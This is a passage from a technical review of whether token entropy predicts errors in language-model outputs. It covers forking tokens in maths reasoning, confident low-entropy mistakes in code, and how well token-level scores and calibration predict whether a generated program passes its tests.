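Other choices do change the circuit. The keyword `posedge` makes a block run when a signal rises from 0 to 1. If a block's list of triggers includes `posedge reset` as well as the clock, the circuit resets immediately instead of waiting for the next clock tick. Either behaviour may be acceptable unless the specification requires one, in which case the other is an error.

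*EARL* interprets high entropy at these keywords as uncertainty about what the circuit should do, not about wording. However, the entropy analysis doesn't label tokens as right or wrong, so it can't show how many of the high-entropy choices were harmless.

### Forking tokens in reasoning

Research on mathematical reasoning often treats high entropy as useful. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half of the tokens had entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20% had entropy above 0.672 nats, which is close to the entropy of an even split between two tokens.

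The words with the highest average entropy included "however", "since", "suppose" and "wait", which connect steps of reasoning or introduce an assumption. Word endings and parts of formulas had the lowest entropy. The researchers call high-entropy tokens forking tokens because the solution can go in different directions after them.

One experiment tested the importance of high-entropy tokens by changing the temperature only at steps where entropy was above 0.672 nats. Lowering it at these steps hurt the results much more than lowering it at all the other steps. Raising it at these steps gave much better results than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense.

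They also trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards solutions that end in the correct answer, and updated the model only at the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with updating at every token, Qwen3-8B did about as well, and Qwen3-32B scored 7.7 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME problems and 11.0 higher on the 2025 ones. Each year has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but training on only the other 80% of tokens clearly made the results worse.

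*What Broke & Why* (2026) found a similar concentration in a much smaller sample of 2,048 tokens from mathematics problems. The higher-entropy half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the change that reinforcement learning made to the model's predictions. Part of this may be automatic, since training that makes a model more certain can change little where the model is already certain.

A warning rule with the same threshold of 0.672 nats would flag a fifth of the tokens, including many in correct solutions. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) compares a correct solution with an incorrect one and finds high entropy at the decision points of both. So a forking token shows where the model makes a choice, but not whether it chooses badly.

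Forking tokens can still lead to errors. *HTPO* (2026) argues that in wrong answers they are more likely than other tokens to be the root cause, because the reasoning changes direction there. This fits the finding that entropy tends to be high where an error begins. Even so, most forks could lead to acceptable solutions, with only a few causing errors.

*ERPO* (2026) took 50 questions that a model could reliably answer and randomly altered either the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy or the 5% with the lowest. It concludes that any deviation at a high-entropy step makes the later reasoning fail. That seems too strong, because *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* found that forcing solutions to begin with improbable words changed correctness little. The results may differ because a random change can produce a token that makes no sense, while the improbable openings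 were still reasonable ways to start.

Training studies also give no simple rule about whether high entropy is good. *ERR+* (2026) cites one study in which suppressing high-entropy tokens lowered accuracy and another in which training a model to minimise entropy improved accuracy. *What Broke & Why* describes a training run in which entropy was low while results on validation problems kept improving. The paper concludes that entropy alone isn't enough to distinguish productive from wasted uncertainty.

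### Separating harmless choices from errors

One remedy is to group continuations by meaning before calculating entropy. Suppose three correct openings with the same meaning have a probability of 0.3 each, and a wrong one has 0.1. The ordinary entropy is 1.31 nats. If the three correct openings count as one option with a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.33 nats. The other 0.99 nats came from the choice among the correct openings.

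The hard part is deciding which continuations are equivalent. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, has the model write several complete answers and groups those that imply each other. If ten answers all name Paris in different words, the semantic entropy is zero. The method is hard to apply to single tokens, because a token such as `result` often has no clear meaning until the rest of the program is written.

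*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works on individual tokens. After "and $1,", the candidates "699" and "499" would give contradictory prices, but choosing between "an" and "the" only affects the wording. The method estimates whether two tokens contradict each other by comparing the tokens that usually appear next to them on Wikipedia. Tokens with the same neighbours can replace each other in a sentence, so the method treats them as contradictory. Its final score is high only when the model divides its probability among contradictory tokens.

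Dentan and colleagues tested the method on 9,359 claims in text from 16 models. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method finds more of the errors with fewer false alarms. The method scored 0.476 and entropy alone scored 0.452, a small overall gain. The method did better when it had to find only the easiest fifth of the errors. Its average precision was then 0.78, compared with 0.69 for an older method that uses a separate language model to check for contradictions.

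This approach would probably work less well for code. Variable names such as `total` and `result` can appear in the same places, so a method based on neighbouring tokens would tend to treat them as contradictory. The same is true of `>` and `>=`, where the difference does matter.

If a stronger model also has high entropy at a flagged step, the flag is more likely to reflect variation in the text. Ahdritz and colleagues used this reasoning in their labelling. But a user who can run the stronger model at every step might get better results by generating the answer with it.

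*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) instead measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, this predicted errors better than the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs of models. But multiple-choice answers can't be harmlessly reworded the way code can. If the second model gives the variable name `total` a high probability, it would give `result` a low one even where both names work, so the method could raise the same kind of false alarm.

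The most direct remedy is to predict which tokens will need editing. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* did this for new code. It counts a token as wrong only if a small repair would change it, so an unusual variable name isn't an error as long as the program works.

Classifiers using the internal activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B identified the tokens to be edited with an AUROC of 0.79 in that model's own code and 0.76 in code from GPT-4o, well above the scores for token probabilities. For GPT-4o's code, the activations were recorded while Qwen2.5-Coder processed the finished code, so this approach can work even when a commercial model returns no probabilities.

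Another method sampled several programs for the same task and checked which parts stayed the same. It scored 0.74 and 0.73, although harmless differences between the samples should also reduce its accuracy.

The classifiers were much less accurate on datasets they weren't trained on. On code from real GitHub projects, the best AUROC was only 0.60. A useful predictor therefore seems to need examples of repairs to similar code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that developers of code-completion tools could get these examples from records of how programmers edit the tools' suggestions.

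## Errors made at low entropy

A lower entropy threshold would catch some of the mismatches that He and colleagues' thresholds miss. But a model can put nearly all its probability on a wrong token, which makes the entropy as low as it is at many correct steps.

### A wrong operator with 98% probability

Suppose the task is to count the students who scored at least the pass mark, and a model writes this function:

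```python
def count_passes(scores, pass_mark):
    passes = 0
    for score in scores:
        if score > pass_mark:
            passes += 1
    return passes
```

The condition uses `>` where it should use `>=`, so the function leaves out every student who scored exactly the pass mark. Suppose the model gave `>` a probability of 0.98 and `>=` the remaining 0.02. The entropy at that step is 0.98 × 0.020 + 0.02 × 3.912 = 0.098 nats, less than a sixth of the lowest threshold that He and colleagues learned.

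A threshold of 0.09 nats would flag the wrong operator, but judging by the failing programs in the drift-point study, it would also flag more than a quarter of ordinary steps. If the task had asked for students who scored more than the pass mark, `>` would be correct at the same entropy, so no entropy threshold could distinguish the two cases.

When a model gives its top token a probability of 98%, that token would be wrong about 20 times in 1,000 even if the model were perfectly calibrated, and more often if it were overconfident. For example, if a model gives `>` a probability of 98% whenever a task contains the phrase "at least", its top token is wrong every time, because "at least" means `>=`.

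### Wrong facts and repeated bugs

Training can produce confident errors. A model learns to predict text, so if most of the training text on a subject repeats the same mistake, the model lowers its loss by giving that mistake a high probability. Its probabilities then match what people write, even though its top prediction is false. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) lists this as a limitation of its entropy-based detector, which may miss false facts that a model has learned strongly.

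*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining leads to false statements wherever a model can't distinguish them from facts, and that these persist because evaluations favour guessing. This explains why a model answers when it lacks the answer, but not why its entropy is low when it does so, since a guess can also have high entropy.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether models repeat known bugs. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in open-source Java projects, and gave seven models the code before each faulty line. They then compared each model's next line with the faulty line and the developers' correction. In one case, the program needed an iterator over the object `p2`, but the developers had written `p1` by mistake, and GPT-3.5 did the same.

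On average, each model wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the correction and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. Guo and colleagues report that 44.44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug, but the counts in their results table give 37% when averaged over the seven models and 40% when all buggy lines are pooled. The share of identical lines ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o. It was 37% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model they tested separately.

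A model may produce a buggy line identical to the historical one without having memorised it, because the programmer's mistake may be a natural one to make. But the results on newer bugs suggest memorisation in GPT-4o. The researchers also tested it on ConDefects, whose faults date from October 2021 to September 2023 and are less likely to be in the training data. Only 21% of GPT-4o's buggy lines there were identical to the historical ones, while the figure for Gemma-7B was 19%, slightly higher than on Defects4J. The two datasets may also differ in other ways.

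The researchers didn't record token probabilities, so their study can't show how many of the repeated bugs had low entropy. They also didn't run the code, so some lines they counted as close to a bug may work.

### Confident answers to the wrong question

A model can also misread a task and fluently carry out the wrong one. In the function above, it might have read "at least" as "more than", in which case `>` would be the right operator and a high probability would be reasonable. The misreading can happen while the network processes the prompt, so the output may contain no uncertain step where the error begins.

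The evidence that models make these errors by misreading the question is indirect. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, selected trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, and then changed only the text around the question. Between 4% and 14% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the prompt and the set of questions. For example, Gemma-2-9B had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a "pentahedron", but answered "pentagon" when the prompt included an added instruction to be correct and factual. "Pentagon" would be correct for a flat figure with five sides, so the model seems to have misread the question, but the experiment can't show that it did.

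In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how confident models are when they make such errors. They used one prompt in which a child asks for help with a school project, and another that describes two students preparing for a test and contains deliberate spelling mistakes. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two largest probabilities, or semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. The corresponding range in *HACK* is 9% to 43%.

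"Certain" can be a weak standard here. For Mistral-7B, it meant a probability above 0.5, and about 20% of the model's errors met that threshold. A token with a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of at least 0.69 nats, so an entropy threshold might flag some of these errors. The instruction-tuned version provides stronger evidence of errors at low entropy. About 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, which means an entropy of at most 0.33 nats if a single rival token has the rest. The larger Gemma-2-27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

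To test whether the confident errors were due to chance, Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions led to them under both prompts. For Llama on trivia questions, the overlap was 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

The models also may not have really known the answers. A model that answers correctly in 90% of samples would still get all five sampled attempts right 59% of the time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a confident error a semantic illusion if some rephrasing, instruction or decoding setting recovers the correct answer, and a confabulation if none does. The classification depends on how many variations a researcher tries, since one more might recover the answer.

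### Near-zero entropy in small models

In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested four models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Average token entropy was below 0.01 bits (0.007 nats) in 91% of the test combinations, whether the answers were right or wrong. Mudgal attributes this to small models skipping the reasoning and immediately writing a short answer such as "A" or "Yes", giving each token a probability above 0.999.

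However, when Mudgal sampled five answers to the same question, they often differed. In one example, the correct answer was B, but Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. The five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C.

These results can't both describe the same distribution. If D had a probability of 0.999, the chance of at least three of five samples giving another answer would be about one in 100 million.

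Averaging can hide one uncertain token among many certain ones, but it doesn't explain the difference here. The outputs had at most 128 tokens, so an average that rounds to 0.000 bits means a total of at most 0.064 bits. By the half-entropy bound, a new sample would have at most a 3.2% chance of differing from the first output at any point.

Temperature doesn't explain it either. Mudgal used temperature 0.7 throughout. Moslonka and colleagues point out that common software returns log-probabilities computed at temperature 1, whatever temperature it uses for sampling. If that happened here, the samples came from an even more concentrated distribution than the measured one, so they should have agreed more often.

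The most likely explanation is that the entropy and the sampled letters come from different contexts. Ordinary answers took 2 to 120 tokens, while the five-sample method typically used about 640 tokens per question, five times the 128-token limit. The samples therefore seem to have run to full length, and the letter taken from each may have followed other text. A different prompt or stopping rule could cause this. The paper doesn't report the probabilities at the sampled letters, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

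The experiment is also small, with 20 to 50 questions per test, and Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 15%, 24% and 35% on the same benchmark in three runs. Small models don't always have near-zero entropy. Yeom and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-0.8B gave its first token a probability of only 30% to 83% on short trivia questions.

### Hallucination as commitment failure

Yeom and colleagues studied how much probability a model gives to the correct answer when it starts to write a wrong one. They tested nine base and nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 3,000 short trivia questions with greedy decoding.

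In this study, the commitment step is the step where the answer begins. An instruction-tuned model given a short-answer prompt usually answers at once, so the study used its first token as the commitment step. Base models often write filler first, such as line breaks.

A correct answer can begin with several different tokens, so the researchers add up their probabilities. They collect these tokens from the datasets' lists of accepted names, including variations in capitalization and spacing. In one example, the correct answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave 0.244 to `Saint`, 0.131 to `C` and 0.115 to `St`, and all the accepted first tokens together had a probability of 0.50. But the most probable token was `Mos`, with 0.312, so greedy decoding began a wrong answer.

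Yeom and colleagues count a wrong answer as a commitment failure if the total for the correct answer was at least 0.2 at this step. Among instruction-tuned models, the share of such failures rose with size:

| Instruction-tuned model | Wrong answers out of 3,000 | Commitment failures among them | Probability of the first token, when that token was wrong | Entropy at the second token, when that token was wrong |
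|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 0.31 | 3.19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 0.44 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 0.33 | 2.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 0.46 | 1.32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The last two columns are averages over commitment failures only. The larger models made fewer errors overall but more commitment failures (780 versus 401 for Llama).

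Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend to instruction tuning, but their data support this only in part. In base models of every size, the average probability of a wrong first token stayed near 0.3, so tuning seems to make large models more confident in wrong answers. But the share of commitment failures also rose in the Llama base models, from 18% to 40%, and instruction tuning can't explain that rise.

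Small models and base models often choose a wrong token because the correct answer's probability is split among several spellings. In the largest instruction-tuned models, one spelling has almost all of the correct answer's probability, but a wrong token has more. For Qwen2.5-72B, the wrong token was typically 1.65 times as probable as the first tokens of all the correct spellings combined. Adding up the spellings' probabilities before choosing therefore helps little. It corrected 7% of the wrong first tokens in the base version of this model and 2% in the tuned version.

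Entropy is not very low at any of these wrong first tokens. The correct answer has a probability of at least 0.2, so the wrong token has at most 0.8, and the entropy must be at least 0.50 nats. More confident errors occur later in the answer, when the first token fits the correct answer, as in "Adam Levine" for Adam Smith. For errors at the second token, average entropy fell from 3.19 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.43 in the largest. The paper doesn't state the unit, but 0.43 is below all nine of He and colleagues' thresholds in either nats or bits. In the two largest base models, average entropy at these errors was above 2.

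Yeom and colleagues emphasize even lower entropy values, 0.05 and 0.10 in the two largest tuned models. These come from answers whose first two tokens both fit the correct answer, such as "George Washington Carver" when the answer is George Washington. The error begins after those tokens, at "Carver" in this example, and the paper doesn't report the entropy there. The example also seems to conflict with the scoring rule, which accepts any answer containing a correct name. Some of these errors may be correct answers that were incomplete or that used a name missing from the lists of accepted names.

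The term "commitment failure" can also overstate what the model knows. A high probability for "Adam" doesn't mean that the model was close to writing "Adam Smith", since many names begin that way. The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity. For full-sentence answers, the paper's main text reports that the correct answer had an average probability of 0.77 at the commitment step of wrong answers, but an appendix describes that probability as near zero.

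### Checks that can catch confident errors

Repeated sampling is a common check, but it would rarely catch the wrong operator in `count_passes`. If each sample reaches the same step with the same probabilities, there is a 90% chance that five samples all contain `>`. Sampling helps more when the uncertain choice comes earlier in the output. Later tokens may then have low entropy in every sample, even though the samples reach different answers.

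In Mudgal's study, the system sampled five answers to each question and passed the question to a larger model when the samples disagreed. This took about six times as much computation as generating one answer. The method raised the accuracy of SmolLM2-360M by an average of 26 percentage points, partly because the larger model answered as many as 80% of the questions on one benchmark. For Gemma3-1B, accuracy fell by 3 points. Its samples agreed on the same wrong answers, so the system did not pass those questions to the larger model.

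Moslonka and colleagues compared average token entropy with SelfCheckGPT, which checks how well ten sampled answers agree. SelfCheckGPT took at least ten seconds per question, while calculating a score from the probabilities of an existing answer took about 80 microseconds. SelfCheckGPT rarely gave better results, and on trivia questions it had a higher AUROC for only one of four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters.

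Voting among several completions didn't solve the problem of repeated bugs either. Guo and colleagues chose the line most similar to the others. Among the chosen lines that resembled either the buggy version or the corrected one, about 51% were closer to the correction, much the same as without voting.

Rewording the prompt can expose errors that repeated sampling from one prompt misses, as the changed answers in *HACK* show. It takes about as much compute as another sample. But confident errors tend to recur under different prompts, so agreement between two wordings doesn't prove that an answer is right. The published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports that existing methods for reducing hallucinations work less well on confident errors than on others, and that a classifier trained on the model's internal activations works better.

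For code, a test can catch the error whatever probability the model gave it. With a pass mark of 50 and a single score of 50, `count_passes` returns 0 instead of 1. Running this test takes almost no computation, but someone has to think of the boundary case and know the right result. A test with scores of 40 and 60 would miss the error. If the model that misread the task also writes the tests, it may list 0 as the correct result for a score of 50, and the faulty code would then pass.

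## From token entropy to whether a program passes its tests

Entropy separated mismatches from matches with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.93 in the nine models that He and colleagues tested. Token entropies from models of similar size usually predict whether a finished program passes its tests with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.7. One cause of the drop is the change of target, because many mismatches are harmless and some real errors have low entropy. But the AUROC would fall even if every failing program contained one error with clearly raised entropy.

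The token-level figure comes mostly from easy comparisons. A typical match is a closing bracket or the second half of a name, and almost any doubtful step has higher entropy than that. Correct and failing programs both contain dozens of these near-certain steps and a few open choices, so programs are much harder to tell apart by entropy than individual steps are. He and colleagues' decoder flags 2.33% of tokens on HumanEval+. If those flags fell at random, 78% of 64-token programs would contain at least one.

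Even when entropy is good at detecting wrong steps, it may be a poor way to tell which programs fail. Suppose entropy separates error steps from ordinary steps with an AUROC of 0.9, and is normally distributed with the same variance for both. Each program has 100 steps, and each failing program contains one error. If we compare one failing program with one correct program, the error has the highest entropy of the 200 steps only 19% of the time. Otherwise an ordinary step has the highest entropy, and that step is about equally likely to be in either program. Ranking programs by their highest entropy therefore separates failing programs from correct ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, or 0.56 if the programs have 300 steps.

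### Mean, maximum and the highest 10%

To score a whole program, researchers have to combine its token entropies into one number. The simplest choices are the mean over all steps and the maximum. A compromise is to average only the highest 10% of steps, or a fixed number such as the highest five. If a 20-token program has 18 steps at 0.03 nats, one at 0.9 and one at 1.26, its mean is 0.135 nats, its maximum is 1.26, and the mean of its highest 10% is 1.08.

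A single error barely changes a program's mean entropy. In the drift-point study, the median entropy was 1.26 nats at drift points and 0.03 at other steps. Increasing one step of a 300-token program from 0.03 to 1.26 nats raises the mean by 1.23/300, or 0.004 nats. The study's summary figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 nats for ordinary steps, so the mean of 300 independent steps would vary by about 0.03 nats by chance. That is about seven times the effect of the error, so a failing program would have a higher mean than a passing one only 54% of the time.

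In the same program, 30 steps make up the highest 10% by entropy. If the error replaces a step at 0.95 nats in this group, the group's mean rises by 0.01 nats. This is more than twice the change in the overall mean, but a mean of 30 steps also varies more from program to program. The maximum doesn't change unless the error is the most uncertain step in the program. It also tends to rise with length, since a longer program has more chances to contain a very uncertain step.

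Therefore, none of these scores is likely to be good at detecting a single typical error in a long program. They can do better if failing programs contain several uncertain steps, for instance because the problem is hard.

Experiments do favour the most uncertain steps over the mean. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues that a few tokens decide whether a program works, and tests the mean of the five highest entropies on open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, used the single most uncertain token in five commercial models, calculating entropy from the most probable tokens only. These are some of the AUROC values for predicting whether a program is correct:

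| Model | Problems | Mean entropy | Most uncertain steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Four Python sets | 0.66 | 0.73 (highest five) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Four Python sets | 0.48 | 0.59 (highest five) |
| Devstral-Small | Four Python sets | 0.55 | 0.67 (highest five) |
| GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench, Python | 0.76 | 0.77 (maximum) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LiveCodeBench, Python | 0.58 | 0.77 (maximum) |
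| GPT-4o | MultiPL-E, Java | 0.64 | 0.65 (maximum) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultiPL-E, Java | 0.60 | 0.64 (maximum) |

Most of the gain seems to come from using the maximum. When Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, the maximum scored between 0.61 and 0.68 and the mean between 0.51 and 0.62. Averaging the highest five steps scored at most 0.013 higher than the maximum.

Comment tokens can be misleading. For Qwen3-14B, *Code Is More Than Text* reports an AUROC of 0.72 when only code tokens count and 0.38 when only comment tokens count. A value below 0.5 means that the model tended to be more certain about the comments in failing programs than in passing ones. Using all tokens still gave the best result, 0.73, so the paper recommends keeping the comments in.

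### Four small code models

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HumanEval+, the 378 problems of MBPP+, and BigCodeBench. They left BigCodeBench out of the AUROC comparison below, which uses mean entropy, because some models passed too few of its tasks.

| Model | HumanEval+ passed | HumanEval+ AUROC | MBPP+ passed | MBPP+ AUROC | BigCodeBench passed |
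|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 34.1% | 0.630 | 46.0% | 0.570 | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 70.1% | 0.615 | 66.1% | 0.567 | 20.6% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 78.0% | 0.639 | 71.2% | 0.524 | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.3% | 0.635 | 65.9% | 0.629 | 8.2% |

Mean entropy was one of 17 scores computed from the generated programs. Some of the other scores measured the differences among up to ten sampled programs, and others came from another model's judgment of the code. No score had an AUROC above 0.70 for any model on either benchmark, and none was the best for every model and benchmark.

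The individual values are imprecise. OpenCoder failed only 36 HumanEval+ problems, so a 95% interval around its 0.639 runs from about 0.53 to 0.75. The differences between models could easily be due to chance, but the signal is almost certainly weak, since the eight values lie between 0.52 and 0.64.

The models' token probabilities were similar in passing and failing programs. On HumanEval+, they averaged 0.947 to 0.962 in passing programs and 0.935 to 0.956 in failing ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang also averaged only the least probable 10% of each program's tokens. If the scores are normally distributed, the published means and standard deviations imply an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.68 for these tokens on HumanEval+, compared with 0.60 to 0.63 for all tokens. On MBPP+, the least probable tokens did no better than the full average. Focusing on the tokens the model was least sure of therefore helped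 less here than in the larger models.

A weak score can still be useful if a user accepts only the programs the model was most certain about. On MBPP+, 46% of all CodeLlama's programs passed, compared with 66% (25 of 38) of the tenth with the highest average probability. For Qwen2.5-Coder, 66% of all programs passed, compared with 79% of the quarter with the lowest entropy. For OpenCoder, selecting programs this way gained almost nothing, and the quarter with the highest average probability passed slightly less often than the rest.

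On BigCodeBench, the same rule was worse than choosing at random for two of the models, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. None of the 10% most certain programs from either model passed, whether Rathnasuriya and Yang ranked them by entropy or by average probability. A random tenth would have contained about seven passing programs from CodeLlama and nine from Qwen2.5-Coder, so chance is very unlikely to explain this.

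Malformed output may be part of the explanation. Failing programs from these two models varied widely in certainty, and some had high probabilities even at their least certain tokens, as very short or repetitive output often does. Qwen2.5-Coder did about as well as DeepSeek-Coder on the other two benchmarks but passed only 94 BigCodeBench tasks, compared with 235 for DeepSeek-Coder. If many of its failures were malformed, checking that each program runs would filter them out. The paper doesn't break the failures down by type, so this is uncertain.

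Instruction tuning lowered the models' entropy on failing programs. On MBPP+, the mean entropy of OpenCoder's failing programs was 0.48 (presumably in nats) for the base model and 0.24 for the tuned one. The entropy of passing programs fell by a similar amount, so the AUROC rose only from 0.49 to 0.52, and the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.11. For DeepSeek-Coder, the AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. Lower entropy after tuning therefore doesn't by itself mean that entropy has become a better or worse sign of a failing program.

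Rathnasuriya and Yang also told models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". In their example, the task was to check whether a number is a difference of two squares, but OpenCoder answered anyway with a program that checked for a sum of two squares.

### Calibration with almost no skill

Average token probabilities above 0.9 are too high as estimates of the chance that a program passes. Rathnasuriya and Yang corrected them with Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never changes direction. They measured the result with the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted chance of passing and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

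CodeLlama's average token probability on MBPP+ was about 0.92 for passing and failing programs alike. Predicting 0.92 for every program would give a Brier score of 0.46 × 0.08² + 0.54 × 0.92² = 0.46, which matches the score the researchers measured before calibration. Platt scaling lowered the score to 0.248. Predicting the pass rate, 0.46, for every program gives the same score (0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248), so calibration had in effect replaced 0.92 with the pass rate.

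The Brier skill score measures the improvement over that constant. With r for the pass rate and B for the Brier score, it is

skill = 1 − B / (r(1 − r))

A skill of 1 is perfect. For CodeLlama's average probability, the skill after Platt scaling was 0.001. On BigCodeBench, its Brier score fell from 0.856 to 0.061, but the skill was again 0.001. The highest skill for any combination of model, score and benchmark was 0.041.

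Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, call this effect bucket collapse, because rescaling moves all the predictions into one narrow range around the pass rate. They had found the same gap between tokens and programs in older models: OpenAI's Codex was well calibrated for single tokens, but only 52% of GPT-3.5's line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests. For comparison, they note that the German weather service treats a skill of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

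The skill is low because the AUROC is low. Calibration changes the predicted probabilities but doesn't make them better at separating failing programs from passing ones. If the scores for passing and failing programs are normally distributed with equal variance, and about half the programs pass, the skill after calibration can reach at most about 0.02 at an AUROC of 0.57, 0.05 at 0.63, and 0.45 at 0.90.

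Some token-based scores have more skill. After Platt scaling, Spiess and colleagues measured a skill score of 0.15 for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval when they multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, but −0.02 when they averaged them. The product falls with every extra token, so it also reflects the length of the program. But length alone had no skill on HumanEval, so it can't fully explain the product's higher score.

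Rakasi and colleagues report correlations between mean token entropy and passing on HumanEval of −0.42 for Llama-3.2-3B, −0.23 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and −0.22 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. The square of such a correlation is the skill of the best straight-line prediction, so the skills are about 0.17, 0.05 and 0.05. Llama's entropy was moderately informative, and the skills for the other two models were close to the best results of Rathnasuriya and Yang.

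The P(True) score had much higher correlations for two of these models, 0.84 and 0.78. In most papers, P(True) is a model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is true. Rakasi and colleagues instead sampled several programs, ran the tests on them and used the share that passed. That share is bound to correlate with whether another program from the same model passes the same tests, and a user without tests can't compute it.

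### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Combining the mean with the maximum has given better results on questions with short answers. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, collect the token entropies of earlier answers as a reference. With F(h) for the share of reference entropies that are no higher than h, their Calibrated Entropy Score is

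CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

If an answer's mean entropy is higher than 80% of the reference values and its maximum is higher than 99%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.99), or 0.89. A high score suggests a hallucination. The reference ideally comes from correct answers, but using all answers, without labels, did at least as well.

The researchers tested ten models on eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each combination of model and question set. CES needs only one answer per question, yet its average rank did not differ significantly from those of the best methods, some of which generate several. It beat SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers, in 80% of the combinations.

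CES improves only slightly on simpler averages. Over the eight sets, its AUROC for Llama-3-8B averages 0.665, compared with 0.660 for length-normalised entropy, a standard score that averages over the tokens of an answer. For GPT-4o-mini, the averages are 0.678 and 0.674. Even this small advantage may be overstated, because Villani and colleagues compared 44 ways of summarising the entropies and built the reference from the same answers they tested.

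The proof that CES becomes more reliable as answers get longer depends on an assumption that doesn't fit code well. It assumes that every token entropy in a hallucinated answer comes from a different distribution than in a correct one. The difference between the means then stays the same as the answer grows, while chance variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n tokens. In a program with a single bad step, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the chance variation, so the error is harder to detect in a longer program. The experiments didn't include code, so they don't show how CES would perform on it.

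### Hard problems and wrong programs

An AUROC for whole programs usually compares programs written for different problems. A score can therefore do well by being higher on hard problems, even if it doesn't separate correct programs from wrong ones for the same problem. Rathnasuriya and Yang, for example, calculated first-token entropy from the prompt, before the model had written any code. On HumanEval+, it predicted CodeLlama's failures with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the mean entropy of the finished program. For the other three models, first-token entropy scored only 0.53 to 0.59.

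Difficulty matters more on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems that range from easy to hard. Klassert (2026), in the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, describes a set of programs written by Qwen3-Coder. Of all the programs, 43% were for easy problems and 17% for hard ones. About a quarter of the programs were wrong, and of those, 11% were for easy problems and 42% for hard ones. These shares imply that the label "easy", "medium" or "hard" alone would predict failure with an AUROC of about 0.77. The maximum entropy in the commercial models scored 0.77 to 0.80 on the same benchmark, so much of its success could come from tracking difficulty.

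A score that mainly reflects how difficult a problem is can still help a programmer decide which programs to test first, but it helps little in choosing between two solutions to the same problem.

Comparing what several programs do gives a stronger signal. Bouchard and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to code by sampling ten more programs for each problem and having a language model group those it judged to behave the same way. The score had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 on LiveCodeBench. But a model can repeat the same mistake. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, sampled six programs per problem and looked at easy problems where at least three were wrong. Five or six of the programs had the same wrong behaviour in 31% of these cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B.

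### Hidden-state probes

Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activations (hidden states), can also predict whether a whole program is correct. Rathnasuriya and Yang found a sign that hidden states contain information missing from the next-token probabilities. In many of the middle and later layers of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, the hidden states were spread over more dimensions for failing programs than for passing ones. They didn't test whether this difference could predict failures.

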